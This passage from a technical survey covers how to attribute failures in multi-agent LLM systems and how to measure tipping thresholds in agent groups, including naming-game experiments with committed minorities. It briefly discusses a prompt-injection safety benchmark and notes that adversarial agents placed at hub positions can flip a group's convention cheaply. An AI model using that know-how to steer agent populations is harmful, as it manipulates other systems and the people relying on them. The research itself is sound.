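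Causal Agent Replay's rule blames the first agent only because it worked first. Suppose each agent makes this mistake 30% of the time and the second doesn't see the first one's report. If only the second report is redrawn, the code still rejects the supplier every time. Redrawing the first report also redraws the second, so the code rejects the supplier in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of reruns. The first agent therefore gets an effect of 0.49 and all the blame, although both made the same mistake.

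A Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result, treats the two equally. It corrects the agents one at a time in every possible order and averages the improvement that each correction brings. Let F(S) be the failure rate after correcting the agents in the set S, and let B be the set of agents that come before agent i in a given order. Then

agent i's share = average over all orders of [F(B) − F(B with i added)].

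If the first checker is corrected first, the failure still happens, and correcting the second checker as well prevents it. The second checker gets the credit in this order, and the first gets it in the reverse order. Averaged over both orders, each checker's share is ½.

The shares of responsibility become unequal if we add a reviewer who could have looked at the list and overruled both reports, but didn't. Correcting the reviewer alone now prevents the failure, as does correcting both checkers. If the three are corrected one at a time, the reviewer's correction prevents the failure in four of the six possible orders, and each checker's does so in one. The reviewer therefore gets ⅔ of the responsibility and each checker gets ⅙, although the reviewer introduced no error.

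Equal shares can hide whether correcting one agent alone would change the outcome. If the code rejected the supplier only when both agents reported a match, correcting either would prevent the rejection, but the shares would again be ½ each. Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which AUDITA uses, distinguishes the two cases. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this agent's action would change the outcome.

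| Measure for each checker | Either report is enough | Both reports are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of correcting that checker alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share | ½ | ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ | 1 |

The Shapley shares don't show whether a developer has to fix both agents, as in the first case, or only one, as in the second. However, they add up to the total effect, while degrees of responsibility don't always do so.

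Shah tested Shapley values on the second kind of case, using an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Keeping one recorded mistake raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and keeping both raises it to 1. Each of the two comes first in half the orders, so its exact Shapley value is (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step.

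The calculation takes much more compute for long runs. Fifty steps have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, so Shah samples random orders instead of testing every combination. Even one order takes about 1,000 reruns if the researcher runs each combination 20 times.

### What the benchmarks measure

By October 2026, accuracy on Who&When had risen well above the early figure of 14%. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, used the model GLM-5.2 and identified the exact step in 52.7% of the logs and the right agent in 72.3%. It first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. When Deng and colleagues instead gave GLM-5.2 the whole log and asked for the answer, it identified the exact step in only 17.9% of the logs, although it came within one step in 46.7%, so the newer model alone does not explain the gain.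 For comparison, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the first step is right for 15.9% of the logs from algorithm-designed groups.

All these scores measure agreement with experts who read the logs, but the experts sometimes disagree with each other. For a similar collection, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports first-round agreement of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined Who&When's labels and found that uncertainty about them was a major reason models appeared to get the step wrong. For example, some logs contain several attempts at the task, and more than one step could reasonably be blamed for the failure.

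A 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, labels errors by experiment instead of expert opinion. Its builders replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, which left 12,326 failures with a known error. These labels have a much better causal basis, but the run-forward confound can still affect them. A run that succeeded once might not usually succeed from the same point, so some of the failures may be due to bad luck after a harmless insertion.

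DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this benchmark, but the benchmark's inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time and so can't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. For the two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning, it found 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on those logs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

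On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds came mostly from different tasks, which may explain much of the classifier's drop, but a high score on inserted errors does not guarantee success on natural ones.

### Corrections, causes and general mechanisms

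A step counts as an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition if changing it would have prevented the failure. This condition is easy to meet because the definition allows any alternative to the step. In the refund example, replacing the order lookup with a note warning that the message is a scam would probably make the agent refuse the refund. The lookup would then count as a cause of the failure even though nothing was wrong with it.

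Anyone claiming that a step caused a failure therefore needs to state what the step is being compared with. The natural comparison for the lookup is another ordinary lookup, and by that standard it did no harm. Causal Agent Replay uses this kind of comparison, so it misses mistakes that agents make consistently. CausalFlow and AgentLocate compare the step with a good action, which is more useful for finding a repair, but a repair does not have to undo the original mistake. In the programming tests, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying a responsible step, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2%.

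*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between the decisive step and the origin, which is the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. If a reviewer could have caught an agent's mistake, a developer may reasonably treat the mistake as the origin and still decide to fix the reviewer.

The same study traced 95 failed runs and found that 40 of them began with a decision by the agent. This does not show that decisions are especially risky, because successful runs also contain many decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to an earlier study of agent groups that found frequent verification failures in successful runs too. Counting labels on failed runs alone therefore cannot show that verification failures make a run more likely to fail.

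The choice of test cases can also create a misleading pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which agents read malicious instructions, and found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure alone doesn't show a weakness in how agents treat such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

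Developers can learn more from replaying many failures than from labels. Suppose a developer takes a random sample of failed runs that contain a certain rule, reruns each without it and counts how many now succeed, using unchanged reruns to show how many would succeed by chance. If the random draws within each run can be held fixed, the share of failures that disappear estimates the probability of necessity defined earlier. It doesn't measure sufficiency, because the sample contains no successful runs. The experiments behind *Who&When Pro* come closer to measuring sufficiency because they add errors to successful runs, but the benchmark leaves out the attempts in which the agents recovered, which would be needed to work out how often each kind of error is enough to make a run fail.

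## Tipping thresholds and how to locate them

How often an error is enough to make a group fail can depend on how many agents make it. A group might still succeed with nine mistaken agents but fail with ten. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the best-known illustration, an imagined crowd of 100 people in a city square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs no other rioters, one needs one, one needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, those two bring in the third, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter needed two instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow.

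People in the first crowd need to see an average of 49.5 rioters before joining, and people in the second need to see 49.51, so the averages could not have predicted the outcomes. A low average does not guarantee a riot either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that if everyone needed to see just one other rioter, they would all wait for someone else to start.

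What matters is the whole distribution. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of people who will join once a share x is rioting. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25%. As long as the standard deviation is below about 12.2 percentage points, no more than about six people in 100 end up rioting. Just above that value, nearly everyone does.

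Chance differences in who turns up can matter just as much. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. Granovetter calculated that 37% of crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. About half the crowds from the same city would therefore produce at most one rioter.

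### Individual and group thresholds

An individual's threshold is the amount of activity by others at which that individual acts. A group's threshold is the value of some variable at which a small change produces a large change in the collective outcome. In the crowd whose individual thresholds follow a bell curve, those thresholds average 25%, and the group's threshold is reached when their standard deviation is 12.2 points. A group's threshold can also be a number of saboteurs, a density of traffic, or the point at which each error starts to cause more than one new error.

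LLM agents rarely have a sharp individual threshold, because their choices are partly random. Macy and Evtushenko studied this kind of randomness by giving each person a probability of acting,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m sets how sharply the person responds. With m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 25 acts with probability 0.27 when 20% of the group is acting, and 0.73 when 30% is. The individual threshold is now the point where the probability passes one half.

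In the simulations, unpredictable individuals mostly made the group more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical standard deviation. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the random response, all of them reached full participation within 25 steps, because somebody always acted early where there was a gap in the thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took only ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. A group's threshold therefore depends on how noisily individuals respond and how many of them there are, as well as on their individual thresholds.

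### Jumps and steep slopes

A steep change in the outcome can be a true jump or a smooth curve that rises quickly. On a smooth curve, a small safety margin improves the outcome slightly, and a designer can see some warning as the outcome worsens. Near a jump, the group may look fine until it fails completely.

Some apparent tipping points come from the choice of outcome measure. Suppose 1,001 agents judge a claim without communicating, and each is wrong with probability 0.49. The majority is then wrong about 26% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.51, the majority is wrong about 74% of the time, even though the average share of agents who are wrong has risen by only two percentage points and no agent has influenced another. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a tipping point by recording the share of agents who are wrong as well as the majority verdict.

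The simplest test for a jump is a finer sweep. If a group is safe with 20% saboteurs and fails with 30%, the researcher tries 22%, 24% and so on. Individual runs are more informative than their average, which rises smoothly whether the change is gradual or a jump. When the change is gradual, runs near the middle of it end with intermediate outcomes, whereas at a jump each run ends either low or high and only the proportion of high ones changes.

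Testing larger populations also helps distinguish a true jump from a smooth curve. Chance matters less in a large group, so if there is a true jump, the range in which some runs tip and others don't narrows as the group grows, while a smooth curve stays the same width.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran this kind of test on square grids of up to 35 by 35 agents, each with the state "yes" or "no". In turn, each agent received the states of its four neighbours and the question, "What state would you like to have?" At low sampling temperatures nearly all the agents agreed, and in two of the three small models the agreement broke down as the temperature rose. Materials such as iron lose their magnetism at a true transition from order to disorder when heated, so it was natural to look for one here.

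De Nobili concluded that there was no tipping threshold. The log-odds of an agent saying "yes" were roughly 2(h + Jk), where h is the agent's own preference, J is the influence of its neighbours, and k is the number of neighbours saying "yes" minus the number saying "no". For the small Llama 3.1 model at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35, so even with four neighbours saying "no", an agent says "yes" about 94% of the time. The agents agreed mainly because they shared a preference, and that preference weakened gradually as the temperature rose.

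The population-size part of the study is harder to interpret. At a true transition, the variance of the group's agreement multiplied by the number of agents keeps growing with group size. For the model Mistral, this quantity grew in direct proportion to group size. Ordinary independent fluctuations, which De Nobili gives as the cause, would leave it unchanged. The growth more likely arose because the analysis pooled two sets of runs, one with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped. In one set nearly all agents ended up on the same side, and in the other only about three quarters did. That gap doesn't shrink in larger groups, so pooling the sets can produce the growth by itself. The whole study took about a billion model calls.

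### Approaching from both sides

Another test is to raise the variable until the group tips, then lower it again. If the group switches back at a different value, it shows hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as current conditions.

Granovetter's bell-curve crowd would start and stop rioting at different average thresholds if people also went home once the riot became too small for them. If the standard deviation stays at 12.2 percentage points while the average threshold falls slowly from a high value, the crowd stays nearly quiet until the average reaches about 25%, when almost everyone joins. If the average then rises again, the riot continues until the average reaches about 75%, because each rioter now sees nearly everyone else rioting. Between 25% and 75%, the same crowd can be either quiet or rioting.

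When a group shows hysteresis, a designer may not be able to undo a failure by reversing the change that caused it. A slow group can seem to show hysteresis just because the researcher changed the variable before the group had settled. A small, noisy group can have hysteresis but seem not to, because a chance fluctuation may eventually tip the group back. Researchers therefore need to report how long they waited at each value.

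### Estimating a threshold from noisy runs

Near a threshold, identical settings produce different outcomes, so researchers usually define the threshold as the value at which half the runs tip. If the true probability of tipping is p, the proportion observed in n runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is √(0.25 / 20) = 0.11. Exactly at the threshold, 6 to 14 of the 20 runs could easily tip. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. In the ring-road experiment described earlier, 6 of the 11 runs with five LLM drivers jammed, so the standard error was 0.15.

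Fitting a curve to the results at several values makes better use of the runs. A common choice is

P(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(f − f*))),

where f is the variable, f* is the threshold and a is the steepness. How precisely the data fix f* depends on the steepness. Suppose the probability of tipping rises from 10% to 90% over ten percentage points of f. Around the middle it rises by about 0.11 per point, so an error of 0.11 in the probability shifts the threshold by about one point. If the same rise takes 40 points, the error shifts the threshold by about four.

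To get an interval for f*, a researcher can repeatedly resample the runs at random and refit the curve each time. Each run, not each agent, is again one observation. Plotting the raw proportions also helps, because this formula assumes a symmetrical curve and will produce a neat threshold even if the data have some other shape.

Runs far from the threshold, where the group always tips or never does, say little about where it lies, so it is more efficient to start with a coarse sweep and then do most runs near the transition. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) automated this by bisection in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They ran 200 simulations at one value, moved to a higher value if fewer than half tipped and a lower one otherwise, and repeated this until they had located the threshold to within one percentage point. With 200 runs, the standard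 error of the measured proportion that tip is 0.035 at the threshold.

### Committed minorities in the naming game

The most thorough measurements of thresholds in LLM groups use the naming game, in which a group must agree on a name without anyone being in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play it in randomly chosen pairs. Both agents pick a name from a list of letters at the same time. Each gets 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt shows an agent both players' choices and the points from its last few interactions, usually five, but doesn't mention the wider group. The program shuffles the letters each time so that their order can't favour one of them.

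Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from always ended up using a single letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than 15 rounds. Agents also reached agreement in further tests with groups of up to 200 and lists of up to 26 letters.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established name. They used only the letters Q and M, and filled every agent's memory with successful interactions using one of them. They then added a committed minority, agents that always play the other letter whatever happens. They counted the name as overturned if 95% of recent interactions succeeded, and for most models they allowed 30 rounds for this. M was the strong name, the one that groups usually settled on when they started with empty memories. (That preference can arise in the group even when single agents have none.)

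| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero for Llama 3.1 means that its agents abandoned Q without outside pressure, so there was no stable convention to overturn. At the other extreme, overturning M among Llama 2 agents required a majority, two thirds of the group.

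These thresholds are approximate. In a group of 24, one agent is 4.2% of the population, so the experiment can't locate a threshold more finely than that. Most conditions had ten runs. Even if all ten tipped, the true probability of tipping could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Llama 3 had only three runs, which lowers that figure to 37%. Its agents also remembered three interactions instead of five and played in a larger group, so the table doesn't compare the models under equal conditions.

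The 95% criterion cannot by itself show tipping in the most striking case, where a single agent overturned Q among 48 Llama 3 agents. That agent takes part in only one interaction in 24, so if nobody else changed, about 96% of interactions would still succeed and the group would meet the criterion without having tipped. Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often the agents used each letter, which distinguishes a group that tipped from one that did not.

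The Llama 3 results also imply strong hysteresis. One committed agent is enough to move the group from Q to M. Removing that agent would not bring Q back, because a Llama 3 group that agrees on M stays there without any committed agents. Returning to Q would take six agents committed to Q. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) supports this inference with a theory of very large groups, in which many combinations of model and word pair have two stable conventions.

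### The same experiment with people

Ashery and colleagues based their design on an experiment with people. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 participants into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and tried to type the same name for it. They earned money if they matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates started to push another one.

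The groups came in five pairs of equal size. The committed minority made up less than 25% of one group in each pair and at least 25% of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the groups with larger minorities, the new name's final share was between 72% and 100%. In one pair, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

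Centola and colleagues compared the 25% threshold they observed with the prediction of a model in which each person plays whichever name they have met more often in their last M interactions. For M = 12 and a large population, the model predicts a threshold of 24.3%. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because they chose M to fit the same participants' choices. It is still a partial test, because the model could have fit individual choices well and got the group's threshold wrong.

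In the model, a longer memory raises the threshold because it averages out the lucky streaks that get a change started. Suppose 25% of the group is committed and nobody else has changed yet. A person starts using the new name after meeting it in most of the interactions they remember. The chance of this is about 10% with a memory of five interactions, but only about 1.4% with a memory of 12. In a large population that follows this rule with a memory of five, the threshold falls to about 17%.

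The LLM agents with a memory of five had tipping thresholds of 0%, 21%, 42%, 46% and 67%. So they were not simply playing the name they had met most often, and the human threshold of 25% is a poor guide to theirs. The experiments also used different criteria, since Centola and colleagues looked for a majority and Ashery and colleagues for almost complete agreement. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Earlier estimates for human groups ranged from 10% to 40%, and Ashery and colleagues cite observational work in which minorities of 0.3% caused large changes.

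### What moves a threshold

Simulations with simple agents let researchers change one condition at a time. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), agents are placed on a grid or a network, and each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two conventions has been more common among its neighbours over the last few steps. Committed agents never change their convention but can move by swapping places with a neighbour.

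Shymanski and colleagues ran a single simulation at each of 50 evenly spaced committed fractions and fitted a curve to the final share of agents using the new convention. They defined the threshold as the committed fraction at which this share, including the committed agents, reaches half. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals in brackets, for 100 agents on a grid with a memory of five steps and a limit of 200 steps.

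| Chance that a committed agent moves at each step | Threshold with four neighbours | Threshold with eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% (32.2–38.1) | 31.7% (29.3–33.5) |
| 0.10 | 12.1% (11.3–12.7) | 15.2% (14.5–15.8) |
| 0.25 | 11.0% (10.5–11.6) | 15.1% (13.8–16.2) |

Tipping thresholds fall by half or more when committed agents move even a little. A committed agent that stays in one place can only influence the same few neighbours. When committed agents move, several of them sometimes surround one ordinary agent and convert it, and nearby converts then help keep each other converted. Committed agents need larger numbers on the denser grid only if they move, because each ordinary agent there has more neighbours to outweigh.

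Longer memories raised the threshold, as in the human model, though each additional step of memory mattered less than the one before. Longer runs lowered the threshold, because the change is permanent once every agent adopts the new convention and nobody is left to spread the old one, whereas the old convention has to survive every step. Shymanski and colleagues fitted a curve to this effect and concluded that enough time could bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. That can't be right for the plain grid, where every position has at least two neighbours and a tie changes nothing, so a single committed agent can never convert anyone. But longer runs do make tipping easier, and this applies to the LLM results too, so a committed group that fails within 30 rounds might succeed in 300.

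Passaro and colleagues studied how the position of committed agents affects the tipping threshold among 10,000 simulated players of the naming game. To make groups this large practical to simulate, they replaced live models with tables of the models' measured response probabilities. On a network where a few agents have many contacts, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions. This order held in every condition tested. An attacker who can choose where to place agents may therefore need far fewer than one who can't. A test in which every agent interacts with every other would not reveal this difference.

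The effect of network structure varied by model. Passaro and colleagues compared groups in which any two agents could meet with groups in which each agent had four fixed partners, using randomly placed committed agents and the strong convention. With fixed partners, the median threshold fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1. So sparse networks do not consistently make LLM groups easier or harder to tip.

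Thresholds in physical tasks shift in the same way. Qi and Guan tested the ring road at four traffic densities and found that in denser traffic, a smaller share of LLM drivers was enough to cause a jam.

A threshold therefore depends on the whole system and the conditions it runs under, not just on the model that runs the agents. Llama 3.1 alone has produced thresholds of 0% and 42% for two letters in the same game, and the median threshold for other word pairs changed with the network. A figure such as "10% of agents can tip the group" means little without the task, the prompt, the agents' memory, the network, the positions of the committed agents, the time limit and the definition of tipping. If a developer changes any of these after testing, the old threshold may no longer apply.

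## Predicting thresholds from the responses of single agents

A developer who finds a threshold by simulating whole groups has to start again whenever the prompt, the model or the network changes. Measuring one agent can take fewer model calls. The developer describes a situation in a prompt, for example that 3 of the agent's 10 contacts have shared a post, asks the model the same question many times and records how often it gives each answer. Repeating this for every situation the agent may meet gives the agent's response function. A program can then simulate a large group by drawing each agent's choice from the recorded probabilities, without calling the model again. Mean-field theory replaces this simulation with equations that use an average in place of each agent's particular neighbours.

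*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) points out that predicting thresholds from single agents' responses works better for LLM agents than for people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. A model that receives the same prompt under the same settings has the same probability of each answer, whether or not the contacts in the prompt exist. The hard part is working out which features of a situation the response depends on.

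### Following the majority

The simplest situation is one in which every agent sees what all the others currently support and remembers nothing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, put agents from ten models in this situation and had them choose between two arbitrary letters. Let m be the share of the group supporting the first letter minus the share supporting the second, so m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first letter approximately followed

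P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high β it nearly always joins the majority. With β = 2, an agent that sees 75% support for the first letter (m = 0.5) chooses it with probability 0.88.

The group's threshold follows from this formula. If a choice of the first letter counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average new choice is P − (1 − P) = tanh(βm). The group therefore settles where

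m = tanh(βm).

For a small majority, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm. Each round of choices therefore shrinks the majority if β is below 1, leaving the group divided, and enlarges it if β is above 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger majority force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which unanimity would take impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues put this critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

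They compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that the largest informal human groups have roughly 200 people. The comparison is loose because human groups rarely need unanimity. With β = 3, a group of 1,000 agents would exceed its critical size, although only two or three of them would dissent at a time.

Most real choices are not between arbitrary letters, and models prefer some options to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h to the formula:

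P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

A positive h favours the first option. The group now settles where m = tanh(β(m + h)), and this equation can have a stable solution on the side the agents don't prefer. For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first option 69% of the time, and the group soon moves to it. But if nearly everyone starts with the second option, about 94% of the group will keep supporting it, because the pull of the majority outweighs the bias. For β = 2, this stable solution disappears once h exceeds about 0.27.

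The researchers fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs had values that allow a trap. To test the theory, they ran ten groups for each of 20 pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups returned to the favoured one. Predictions of how many stubborn agents were needed to tip a group also agreed well with the simulations, though individual results scattered around them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call the trapped groups "misaligned", meaning only that they hold the opposite opinion to the one they would reach from an even split.

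### When the response depends on memory

In the naming game described earlier, an agent sees only its own recent encounters, so its situation is the content of its memory. Ariel Flint and colleagues measured the response to every possible memory in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words to choose from, an encounter has four possible outcomes, because each player may have picked either word. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore be in any of

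1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

memory states. For each state, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each word as its next token, so they did not have to sample answers. They did this for eleven word pairs and four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Llama 3.1 70B.

An earlier version of the study describes two checks on this shortcut. The first compared the recorded probabilities for Phi-4 with 1,000 generated answers in each of 64 memory states. Four states differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three. The second compared simulated groups with groups of live agents for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results were close. With only 50 live runs per group size, or 20 for Llama, the second check could have missed differences of ten percentage points.

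The simulations showed that a group may not choose the word its members prefer at the start. With groups of 24 Llama or GPT-4o agents, interaction had three different effects:

- It amplified a preference. Agents that initially favoured "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" even more often.
- It created one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
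- It reversed one. Agents that initially favoured "straight" over "gay" formed groups that favoured "gay".

This is possible because the initial preference is the response in only one of the 1,365 states, the empty memory. Suppose two agents first choose A or B with equal probability. If they match, they keep that word; otherwise, each chooses B with probability 0.7 in every later round until they match. Each later round then produces a match on B with probability 0.49 and on A with probability 0.09, so 0.49 / 0.58 = 84% of pairs that start with a mismatch end up with B. Half of all pairs start with a mismatch and another quarter match on B immediately, so 67% of pairs end up with B, although neither agent preferred it at the start. If each agent instead chose A with probability 0.6 in the first round, 57% of pairs would still end up with B.

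Larger groups have more mismatches to resolve before they agree, so their members' responses to mixed memories can matter more. This may explain why the Llama groups reversed their preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents. Responses to mixed memories also differ between models. Single agents of all four models initially had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

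### Why large groups are more predictable

In a small group, a few chance matches can decide the outcome before the agents' tendencies have much effect. Chance averages out in a larger group, so the outcome depends more on those tendencies. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 59.9% in groups of 3 to 72.0% in groups of 10, 98.1% in groups of 100 and essentially 100% in groups of 1,000.

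Flint and colleagues define the critical size as the number of agents above which every agreement is on the same word. It was as low as 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". The estimates depend somewhat on the number of runs, because even if 1,000 runs all end with the same word, agents could still agree on the other word in up to about three runs in a thousand.

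For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with mean-field equations. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents from state k as they have new encounters, and the second adds those whose latest encounter puts them in state k. The share stays constant when the two balance.

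Complete agreement on a word is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement is stable either on the favoured word only or on each of the two words. In the second case, a large group that starts with empty memories always moves to the favoured word, but a group that already agreed on the other word would stay with it. A test that starts only from empty memories would miss this second stable state.

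Some large groups never agreed. When the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", Llama groups above a certain size reached agreement less often as they grew. For "less" and "more", the equations show that agreement on either word is unstable, so the group drifts away from both and stays mixed. For "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable. A developer who tested only small groups would have seen a convention form every time.

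Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups of neutral agents still developed a preference, which grew stronger with group size. The researchers have not yet thoroughly tested whether reversals occur in this version.

### A post on a network

In these studies, any agent could see or meet any other. On a social platform, agents see only the accounts they follow, and some follow far more accounts than others. To study how a post spreads under these conditions, Baumann and Starnini placed 1,000 agents on three kinds of network: a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, a denser one with five, and a hub network in which most agents have three to five contacts and a few hubs have many more.

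The agents all ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Their prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, and included a one-sentence political post and the number of accounts the agent followed that supported it. The agent answered yes or no to sharing the post. A random set of agents, the seeds, shared it at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent got another chance to share it, and no agent could withdraw a share. The cascade ended when no more agents shared the post.

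The response function here, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares the post when asked once, given that m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k as high as 155, for a total of about two million queries per post.

Neither the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared a post nor their number was enough to predict whether the agent would share it, although classic theories of contagion assume that people respond to one or the other. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, the probability that the agent would share was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them to have shared, but a smaller fraction. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not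 to share once about six (30%) had done so, whereas agents with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18 (about 10%).

Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with the earlier finding that the majority force weakens in larger groups. Both results show that group size matters, but on the network the midpoint of the response moved. De Marzo and colleagues' β describes only how steep the response is, because they swapped the labels of the two options at random, which keeps the midpoint at 50%.

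The wording of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent's probability of sharing it was 0.82 if the post supported the right to own a gun and at most 0.23 for the other three posts.

### From one decision to a cascade

Because agents decide again whenever another contact shares the post, the probability that an agent has shared by the end is higher than the probability at any single request. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 after its first contact does, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252, so the probability that it has shared is 1 − 0.252, or about 0.75. In general,

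F(m, k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(j, k)),

where the product runs over j = 1, 2, …, m. Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if each decision is independent of the agent's earlier ones.

To get from F to the whole network, let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared the post. That agent was either a seed, with probability ρ₀, or it shared because of its other contacts. Each of those contacts has also shared with probability q, so q appears on both sides of the equation:

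q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ qₖ A(k, q).

Here qₖ is the probability that the agent at the end of the link has k contacts. It gives extra weight to well-connected agents, because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares because of its other k − 1 contacts, averaged over how many of them have shared:

A(k, q) = Σₘ C(k − 1, m) qᵐ (1 − q)^(k − 1 − m) F(m, k),

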